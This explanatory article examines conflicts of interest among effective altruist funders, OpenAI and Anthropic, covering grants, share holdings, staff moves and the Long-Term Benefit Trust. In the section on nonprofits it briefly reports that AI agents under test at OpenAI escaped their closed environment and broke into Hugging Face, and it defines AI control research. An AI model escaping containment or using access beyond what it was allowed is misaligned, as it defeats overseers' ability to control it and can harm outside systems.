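# Effective altruist funders, frontier AI labs and conflicts of interest

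## What is the conflict of interest, and who is involved?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Risk from AI became one of their main causes, and over the past decade they funded much of the research on it. Some of them also invested in or went to work for the companies that build the most capable AI models, or have spouses and friends who did. The closest ties are to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and there are older ties to OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Critics argue that these ties have distorted what researchers and advocates tell the public about AI, though they disagree about in which direction.

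### How effective altruists came to care about AI

Effective altruism began with charity for the poor. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective, as Forlini recounts in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Three years later Ord, MacAskill and others launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, which included Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history, claims that the movement used global poverty to draw people into its real cause, AI.

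The funders say one line of reasoning led them from poverty to AI. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), their neglectedness (how little other donors spend on it) and their tractability (how far more money would help). It started to fund AI safety in 2015, when few other donors were interested. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains that the outcome seemed improbable but would be so large that it deserved attention anyway. This argument is attractive because if a research programme lowers by one in a thousand the chance of an event that would kill all eight billion people alive, it saves eight million lives in expectation. Its weakness is that nobody can measure the one-in-a-thousand reduction.

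The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and writers who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), but many of its members never joined that movement and others have left it. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas) reports that some observers expect effective altruism to fade away.

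Whether people call themselves effective altruists is therefore a poor guide to their ties to the movement. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), many consider Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now denies any link. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that he publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge. People who stop using the label may still have friends in the movement, receive its grants and hold its beliefs. Taking a grant from an EA funder also doesn't show that someone agrees with EA, since recipients may share none of the funder's philosophy.

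### The funders, the labs and the nonprofits

Much of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give his fortune away. Coefficient Giving chooses most of the recipients. Its staff study causes and recommend grants, most of which Good Ventures pays for. The arrangement grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the health charities that do the most good per dollar. The grantmaking side became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It took its new name as it began to seek money from other donors, who supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

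By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had given away about $7 billion for work on global health, farm animals and AI. Although its giving is spread across these causes, it provides an unusually large share of the funding for AI safety. In a 2025 appeal for more funders to enter the field, its staff acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". Publications that cover this subject often have a stake in it too. Transformer, which quoted that statement, disclosed in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

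Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is another of the field's large early donors. He and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, as was Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models. One of them, OpenAI, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and is now a company in which a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, holds a large stake. The foundation has become a big grantmaker and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, another frontier lab, in 2021 and promised to put safety at the centre of the business. Its seven co-founders include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. Google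 DeepMind is also a frontier lab, and it too has hired effective altruists.

Several nonprofits work on AI from outside the labs. METR tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Redwood Research works on AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system in check even if it is trying to get round its overseers. Epoch AI tracks the technology's progress. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporting and publishes Transformer. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. These groups have small staffs compared with the companies they watch, but some of them do work that no government agency does. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in outside analysts, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on its premises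 with two METR researchers, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood that grant, of about $36 million, in November 2025.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard account comes from medicine, where doctors prescribe the products of companies that pay for their research. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) described the central problem as the influence of a secondary interest on a judgement that should serve a primary one. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, built on this work. Its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that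 creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action on a primary interest.

The primary interest is what the job exists to serve, such as the health of a patient or the truth of a research result. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, relatives and colleagues. The committee did not consider money more corrupting than the other secondary interests, but rules concentrate on it because outsiders can count it.

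Suppose Maya works for a nonprofit that tests AI models. A foundation pays her salary through a yearly grant and also owns shares in the company whose newest model she has to assess. Her primary interest is an accurate assessment, since other people will rely on it for their safety. Her secondary interests are her salary and her standing with the people who decide whether to renew the grant that pays it. Although she owns no shares herself, a damning report could lower the value of the foundation's shares, leaving it with less money for grants.

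Maya has a conflict of interest from the moment she takes the assignment, even if she goes on to write a harsh report. The term describes her situation and doesn't judge her character. No one in the story needs to be greedy, either. The foundation might plan to spend all its gains on malaria nets. The National Academies committee treated most secondary interests as legitimate, even desirable, and objected to them only where they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

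The committee gave two reasons for looking at Maya's circumstances instead of trying to find out whether she is biased. First, an assessment involves dozens of small choices (which tests to run, how long to spend on breaking the safeguards, which failures to include in the summary), and an outsider who reviewed them all would still not know her motives. Second, a serious attempt to find out would be intrusive and slow. Readers without access to the model can't judge the report on its merits either, and those with access may spot an error only after the company has released the model. Her circumstances also affect public confidence, because even a sound report may persuade nobody if readers have reason to suspect its author.

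Even a sincere assurance from Maya would settle little. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) reviews the research on such influence and cites medical studies in which physicians denied that financial incentives swayed them, although their behaviour showed the effect. Hagendorff and Meding also searched more than 10,000 papers from the main machine-learning conferences of 2015 to 2019. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three papers in the whole collection included an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. At that time, AI researchers did not routinely declare their interests in the way that medical journals require.

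Government ethics rules often sort conflicts of interest into actual, potential and perceived ones. Under the OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, written for its member countries' civil services, an official has an actual conflict if her private interests could improperly influence her duties. Maya has an actual conflict. If she worked on malaria for the same foundation, her conflict would be potential, and it would become actual when she moved to AI testing. If the foundation had sold its shares last year and her readers had not heard, the conflict would be only perceived, or "apparent" in the wording of the guidelines. The test for a perceived conflict in OECD (2026) training slides is whether a reasonable observer could see one, even if none exists. If Maya deleted a bad result to please the foundation, that would be misconduct under the guidelines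 rather than a conflict of interest.

The Institute of Medicine committee objected to distinguishing between actual and perceived conflicts. It argued that the distinction can suggest nothing is wrong until someone has been swayed, and that it lets "uninformed people or predisposed reporters" cast suspicion on proper conduct. The committee and the OECD disagree less than they appear to, because the OECD calls a conflict actual as long as the interest could sway the official, which is close to the committee's idea of risk.

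The severity of a conflict depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. A large secondary interest, a long and close relationship and wide personal discretion all make undue influence more likely. The potential harm is greater when a decision affects more people and when nobody independent checks the work. AI safety is a difficult field by these criteria. Coefficient Giving says that when a goal is hard to measure, such as reducing the chance of a global catastrophe, formal estimates of value for money are less helpful and its staff rely more on qualitative judgement. That may be the only sensible way to make such grants, but it gives the grantmaker a great deal of discretion.

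There is less agreement on how far the concept of a conflict of interest should extend beyond money. The OECD guidelines include family ties and personal affiliations. *The Role of Intellectual Beliefs and Professional Culture* (Shackel 2017) considers whether a person's convictions and professional culture can also be sources of conflict. But because everyone has convictions, a rule that treated all of them as conflicts would apply to everyone.

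Suppose Maya softens her report because she sincerely believes that a scandal would hand the market to a more reckless competitor. The National Academies would call that a conflict of obligation, a clash between two duties that both have a claim to come first. It differs from a conflict of interest because her salary didn't motivate her, though she may be wrong about the competitor. An outsider would see no difference between this and softening the report to protect her salary.

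### Two opposite charges

Some critics say the ties make safety advocates too lenient with Anthropic. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has gone further and accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". These critics usually take the danger from AI seriously, and they object that the movement's money and friendships protect one of the companies creating it.

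Some critics say the same ties lead advocates to exaggerate the danger, to Anthropic's advantage. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes this charge against the backers of organisations that warn about AI. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown through political committees, philanthropies and research groups.

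Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes and rejects several accounts of how Anthropic would profit from talk of extinction. On one account, such talk is advertising, because it implies that AI is powerful enough to be useful to businesses. On another, it draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular account is regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve the companies they are meant to govern. If AI is too dangerous for most firms to build, the law may allow only a few large ones to build it.

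This charge has powerful supporters in the US government. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. These accusers have interests of their own. Forlini reports that the Trump administration wants to avoid AI regulation because it fears losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market.

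The two charges point in opposite directions, but Bass (2026), a commentator on X, makes both. He calls METR an evaluator on Anthropic's payroll and also accuses Anthropic's "network" of running a machine for spreading doom. By payroll he means indirect funding. In his account, Anthropic's rising share price benefits Good Ventures, which funds the organisations that he says pay for METR. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies.

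Leniency and exaggeration would also produce different evidence. If people with ties to Anthropic are lenient towards it, we would expect them to criticise it less than they criticise a rival that behaves the same way. If they exaggerate, we would expect them to rate the danger from AI higher than equally informed people without such ties do, or to favour rules that suit Anthropic better than its competitors. Maya could do both in one report, with an opening chapter that makes AI in general sound more dangerous than her tests showed and a results chapter that leaves out the worst things this company's model did.

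## How did effective altruist money come to be tied to OpenAI and Anthropic?

Effective altruists first donated to OpenAI and later bought shares in Anthropic. The tie to Anthropic creates the stronger financial interest, because shareholders gain if the company grows richer and donors do not. Both the donors and the investors said they wanted to make AI safer.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in instalments of $10 million a year. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, and he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant, stresses that the money was "not an investment" and that the funder held no equity (ownership share) in OpenAI.

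Open Philanthropy wanted influence, so it proposed a partnership when OpenAI asked about funding for safety research. Its staff believed that a few organisations at the front of AI research would shape how the technology turned out, and they considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best examples. They hoped a close relationship with one of these organisations would lead to more research on risk, make the subject more respectable and put them in touch with leading researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

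The grant was much larger than any the funder had made to other groups working on AI risk. The funder's staff argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast has held up well. The sum mattered to OpenAI too, since $10 million was roughly a third of what it spent in 2017.

According to a short section near the end of the page, headed "Relationship disclosures", Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at the recipient, OpenAI, were technical advisers to the donor, Open Philanthropy, and lived in the same house as its director, Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

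These ties were more than private friendships, because Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates "in large part" on its technical advisers' opinions. It consulted them again while considering the grant. It did not say which advisers it meant, so Amodei and Christiano may not have taken part, but the grant page mentions no recusal by them or by Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy even counted the existing "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage, because they would make communication easier. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

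Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing these facts, and someone with no ties to the people involved could have reached the same view of OpenAI's importance. But nobody can know whether Karnofsky would have offered the same terms to an equally promising laboratory where he had no friends. The conflict was severe by the National Academies' criteria, because the relationships were close, the sum was large and the funder had wide discretion.

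Partnership also gives a funder a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A director who attacks a company in public is likely to hear less from its staff in private, and Open Philanthropy hoped to gain those private conversations. Open Philanthropy's staff worried more about a recipient becoming too dependent on its funder. They explained in a footnote that an organisation that gets most of its budget from one source may end up accountable mainly to that source. They were comfortable with OpenAI because it had other income, but admitted that this was less true of their other AI grantees. Open Philanthropy therefore had more influence over the small groups that studied AI risk than over the company it wanted to steer.

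Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). By then he had married Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Moskovitz, whose fortune funded the grant, fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company grew more commercial, according to a New York Times story that Jacobine (2026) excerpts in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

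Members of the movement still argue about whether the grant was a mistake. Critics say it gave OpenAI an undeserved reputation for safety, drew idealistic people to work there and may have sped up the technology. They also say it brought little control, since Sam Altman returned as chief executive within days of the board dismissing him in November 2023. Defenders reply that the money was meant to secure a say in governance, not to speed up research, and that $30 million was a low price for a board seat at a future leader in AI. They think the mistake was giving up the seat. That is a fair defence of the decision as it looked in 2017, but judged by its stated purpose, the grant had little lasting effect.

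### The first investors in Anthropic

In 2021, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, were among the other investors. Moskovitz also became a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. His grantmakers knew Anthropic's Dario Amodei well, since Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy while he was at OpenAI.

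According to the EA Crux Project, a machine-written wiki and therefore a weak source, Anthropic was worth $550 million just before the round. If that is right, the investors together bought about 18 per cent of the company ($124 million out of $674 million). Anthropic issued new shares in later rounds, which reduced that percentage, but the company's value grew far faster than the percentage shrank.

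Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, later invested much more, paying $500 million in 2022 for non-voting shares in Anthropic. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the shares passed to its bankruptcy estate. Fortune reported that the estate's sales in 2024 brought in at least $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers. None of the gain reached the charities that Bankman-Fried had promised to support.

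FTX no longer stands to gain from Anthropic's success, but its collapse still affects how charities think about large donors. Transformer notes that the organisations that could receive the most from Anthropic's rise, including Coefficient Giving, remain wary because of it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

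### Tallinn's defence

Tallinn has publicly responded to criticism of people who fear AI but invest in it, and he accepts that the criticism is partly fair. His policy is, roughly, to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He doubts that his money made AI arrive much sooner, because well-known founders can raise funds easily and Anthropic would otherwise have turned to venture capitalists. He thinks the founders chose investors like him because they did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a large part.

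He also argues that shares in AI companies are a kind of insurance for an investor who plans to give the proceeds away. The shares will rise sharply if AI progresses fast, which is when research on its dangers will most need funding. If progress is slow, they will disappoint, but the research will be less urgent.

This is a good argument for owning AI shares of some kind, but a weaker one for owning part of a frontier lab. Shares in a chipmaker would also rise if AI advanced quickly, and they would leave their owner freer to judge the labs. The argument does not address how the investment affects the investor's own opinions. Tallinn concedes that investing signalled approval of Anthropic, which made him hesitate at the time, and that the names of safety-minded investors may have helped the company recruit.

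Asked in effect whether he regrets it, Tallinn is unsure. He does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, but he allows that the harm may not be visible yet. He also finds it frustrating that people in this field often cannot tell whether an action helps or hurts.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, turned down the same opportunity to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid endorsing the company's plans or taking part in work that he thought increased the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. An investor could therefore foresee this conflict of interest, but avoiding it meant giving up a great deal of money that he might have donated.

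### The transfer and the stock market listing

Moskovitz and Tuna tried to address the conflict by giving away their Anthropic shares. They moved the stake into a nonprofit early in 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the New York Times. He declined to name the nonprofit.

Anthropic shares did not trade on a stock exchange until 19 November 2026, when they debuted on the Nasdaq. The company had priced them the day before at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, puts the company's value at that price at about $1.5 trillion. This figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

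Anthropic's initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. A separate private sale brought Anthropic another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*). The wider market was also falling, with US share indexes at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

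At the closing price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about $260 billion less than at the opening price. If a charity had owned one thousandth of the company, its stake would have lost about $260 million between the opening and the close, more than many large foundations give away in a year, but would still have been worth more than at the listing price.

Moskovitz used the occasion to criticise the company. He told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that AI was advancing too quickly. He added that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". He had voiced similar worries in several social media posts. His statement suggests that the company has not turned out as he hoped, though he did not say that the investment was a mistake.

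Moskovitz's statement counts against the idea that a financial tie to Anthropic is enough to silence a funder. He made it on the most important day in the company's commercial history, when it would attract the most attention. However, criticizing something that only Anthropic had done would have been a harder test. Moskovitz asked every frontier lab to slow down, which would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals, and Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September.

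*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. Past funding is therefore weak evidence of how the company and its early supporters get on today.

### Where did the shares go?

The spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so others have guessed. In a widely shared post on X in September 2026, Bass claimed that the shares had gone to the couple's Good Ventures Foundation. He said the shares were worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He concluded that the evaluators and journalists the foundation supports have too much at stake to let Anthropic fail.

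ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarises the foundation's public tax returns up to June 2024. At that date the foundation had assets of $7.94 billion, or $7.76 billion after debts. The second figure is close to Bass's but measures something different, the net value of everything the foundation owned, at least six months before Moskovitz and Tuna gave their Anthropic shares away.

The Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists about $2.4 billion in company shares and $2.3 billion in investments classed as "other", with the rest mainly in cash and bonds. Moskovitz gave the foundation $1.9 billion that year, almost all in publicly traded securities. Those securities cannot have included Anthropic shares, which did not trade publicly until November 2026.

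The filings up to June 2024 therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim. The return for July 2024 to June 2025 should settle it, because a foundation has to describe large gifts of property and give the date it received them. Siviq, a site that indexes nonprofits' tax returns, lists two returns for the foundation under 2024, and the later one may cover those months. It also lists Tuna as a director of several other nonprofits, including Coefficient Giving Advisors and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The shares could be in one of those, or in an organisation with no public connection to the couple.

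Bass's valuation is more plausible than his evidence for the location. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-written profile, also puts the transfer at $500 million, but it is not strong evidence and identifies the recipient only as "a nonprofit vehicle". Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. If the stake was worth $500 million then and grew in line with the company's valuation, it would have been worth about $7.8 billion at the May 2026 valuation and about $12 billion at the listing price. Both figures are somewhat too high because they ignore the shares Anthropic issued in between. The New York Times said only that the stake was worth "billions of dollars".

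If Bass is also right about where the shares are held, and the foundation's other holdings kept their June 2024 value, shares worth $500 million would have made up about 6 per cent of its assets in early 2025. At $7.7 billion, they would have made up about half. The foundation would have come to depend on Anthropic without buying more shares, because this holding grew so much faster than the others.

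Even then, his conclusion that many of METR's funders would "go under" along with Anthropic does not follow. In the year to June 2024, the foundation spent about $377 million on its charitable work. Its assets at the end of that year, excluding the transferred shares, would have covered the same spending for 21 years. They would last less time than that in practice, because its spending has probably grown since and a crash that ruined Anthropic would no doubt lower the value of other technology shares. The foundation would have to give away less than it hoped to, but it would not be in danger of closing.

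### What a gift of shares removes, and what it leaves

Moskovitz and Tuna cannot keep any gain on the Anthropic shares they gave to charity. Giving up those shares, worth billions of dollars, removed a large secondary interest. Critics who describe Moskovitz as growing rich from Anthropic's listing are wrong about those shares.

The charity, by contrast, now owns the shares, so the amount it can give away rises and falls with their price. A charity with $1 billion in bonds and $8 billion in Anthropic shares that spends 5 per cent of its assets each year would give away $450 million a year. If the share price halves, its assets fall to $5 billion and its yearly giving falls by $200 million, to $250 million. Nobody at the charity loses any personal wealth, but some of the people who expected that $200 million in grants will lose their jobs.

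For some charities, the link is partly legal. A private foundation in the United States must distribute roughly 5 per cent of its investment assets each year, so if its shares rise in value it has to give more away, whether or not its staff have found good ways to spend the money. In the year to June 2023, this rule required the Good Ventures Foundation to pay out about $197 million after adjustments, and it paid out $338 million.

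Coefficient Giving already expects to expand. Pollard reports that in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it anticipated much more funding for such work, and that Alexander Berger said the organisation "might grow a lot". This growth need not depend on the couple's old stake, because Anthropic's founders and employees have also promised large donations and Coefficient Giving hopes to advise new donors.

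Moving shares from a donor to a foundation would do little to help Maya, the AI tester whose salary came from a foundation with shares in the company she assessed. A damning report that might have cost the wealthy donor some of his fortune might instead cost the foundation part of the budget that pays her. The transfer could therefore remove the donor's conflict of interest but bring the conflict closer to her.

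The charitable purpose may also make the pressure harder to resist. Someone who would be ashamed to soften a report for a bonus could find it easier to do so to fund malaria nets, because she would not feel greedy. How often people reason this way is unknown.

A charity can break its financial link to Anthropic by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of other investments, so that bad news about the company would barely affect its budget. But it would miss further gains if Anthropic keeps growing, and it would lose the insurance that Tallinn describes, in which money for safety research arrives just as AI speeds up. Trustees might reasonably keep some of the shares for that reason. They would then be accepting a conflict of interest in return for larger expected grants, and the people they fund would need to know about it.

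Keeping the recipient secret prevents this. Maya's connection to the shares is remote if they belong to a charity that pays only for bed nets, but it is direct if they belong to the foundation that pays her, and readers of her report should then be told. She can't declare an interest that her funder hasn't disclosed to her, and her critics can't rule one out. The couple could easily give an accurate public reply to Bass's account by naming the recipient, but they haven't.

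## Who moved from the funders to the labs?

Several people who helped effective altruist donors decide what to do about AI now work at Anthropic or have served on the body that elects most of its directors. The best-known is Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Karnofsky's path to Anthropic

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, which he helped run until July 2023. He built up its staff from a handful of people and led it to give much more weight to global catastrophes, according to *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024).

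In April 2024 Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute, as a visiting scholar. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives his marriage as one of the reasons. People were unsure how much say he still had over Open Philanthropy's grants, and he thought clearing this up would help the funder, especially as his wife was the president of a major AI company. He also wanted to get away from the power a funder has over the people around it. But he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being".

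At Carnegie he studied which AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe and how to detect them early. He also presented voluntary safety commitments as a pragmatic way to reduce risk. One such commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. He was an outside scholar making the case for a kind of policy that his wife's company had adopted. Carnegie disclosed on his profile that he was married to Anthropic's president and had "financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI via his spouse".

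When Karnofsky announced the move, a reader suggested that he might be among the ten or so people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he would sell the shares. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no plans to sell or donate all her shares and that the decision was hers. The shares also carried voting rights, so giving them up could affect who controlled the company. He added that selling would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president. He wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would either lower the shares' value or not affect it.

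Selling the large shareholding would reduce his secondary interest, though he was right that his marriage would still leave him with a serious conflict of interest.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. He mainly works on designing its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is an affiliate. The move made his position clearer, since nobody would mistake an employee for a neutral scholar, but it also gave him more influence over the company's decisions. He now helps write rules that could delay the products of the company that employs him and his wife.

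### Christiano and Carlsmith

Paul Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate and technical adviser, has older and looser ties to Anthropic. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2023 became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As a trustee he owned no Anthropic shares, so his ties to the company were old friendships and his role in overseeing it. He left the Trust in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute.

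Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should think and behave. He had joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led the team that examined the beliefs about AI underlying its choice of causes.

Carlsmith was used to publishing his views, and he settled what he could write before he took the job. He needs Anthropic's approval for anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he agreed to keep the company's communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential information and a lack of time. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do the public writing he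 wanted to do.

Carlsmith's announcement suggests that the terms have some substance. He wrote in it that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Anthropic's communications staff saw the announcement before he published it. Few new recruits in other industries would say this of their employer. However, Carlsmith was already a well-known writer whom Anthropic wanted to hire, and a junior researcher may not get the same terms. He also said that he would not feel obliged to speak out each time he disagreed with the company, so his silence on a subject reveals little about what he thinks.

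He made the move despite a worry that Anthropic already attracts too much of the field's talent. So many safety researchers in one company might come to think alike, he wrote, and people might become less willing to speak out against Anthropic in particular. If the company went wrong, much of the field would go wrong with it. He accepted that his own move would make this slightly worse. He thought the specific job was worth it, and that safety-minded colleagues would also gain something from working together. (He considers Anthropic good for the world on balance, and accepted its shares for the time being despite the conflict of interest.)

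No one seems to have published a count of how many grantmakers and safety researchers have moved to the labs. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists, but the company now has more than 5,000 staff. If 200 of them had come from safety nonprofits and funders, they would be only 4 per cent of Anthropic's staff, but their departure would have badly hurt their former employers, most of which are small. Cases such as Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's can't show how many people moved, because junior staff, unlike senior staff, usually don't announce their moves. A proper count would trace where everyone who worked at these organisations in a given year works now. It would also need to include people who moved the other way.

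### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no money at stake some control over the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But in an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that these directors are allowed to put the public first but have little incentive to do so.

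The company therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to a group of trustees. These shares pay no dividends and carry no vote on general shareholder matters, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they control grew in stages from 2023 and is now four of seven. The company must also notify the trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

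The seven founders control the other three seats. When Anthropic listed on the stock exchange, it issued a company they jointly own one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders can therefore outvote the ordinary shareholders, who divide the remaining 49.9 per cent. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company after the listing, but their shares carry no general vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

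Suppose Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous. The trustees could not forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise the board to delay the release. If the board refused, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected with people who shared their concern, and a majority of the new board could overrule the managers. The managers might release the model before this happened, so the Trust is better suited to choosing careful leaders in advance than to stopping a particular decision.

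The trustees also lack full control over one of the Trust's four seats, the "designated" one. If they want to fill it, or to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of the company's staff, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Without that seat, the trustees and the founders have three directors each, so in a serious dispute the majority could depend on employees, many of whom own shares that would lose value if the trustees got their way.

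The Trust has already lost its board majority once. Its appointees first made up most of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined them. Jay Kreps, another Trust appointee, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. For at least five months, Dario Amodei could therefore have had the deciding vote on an evenly split board. The trustees could have prevented this by appointing another director.

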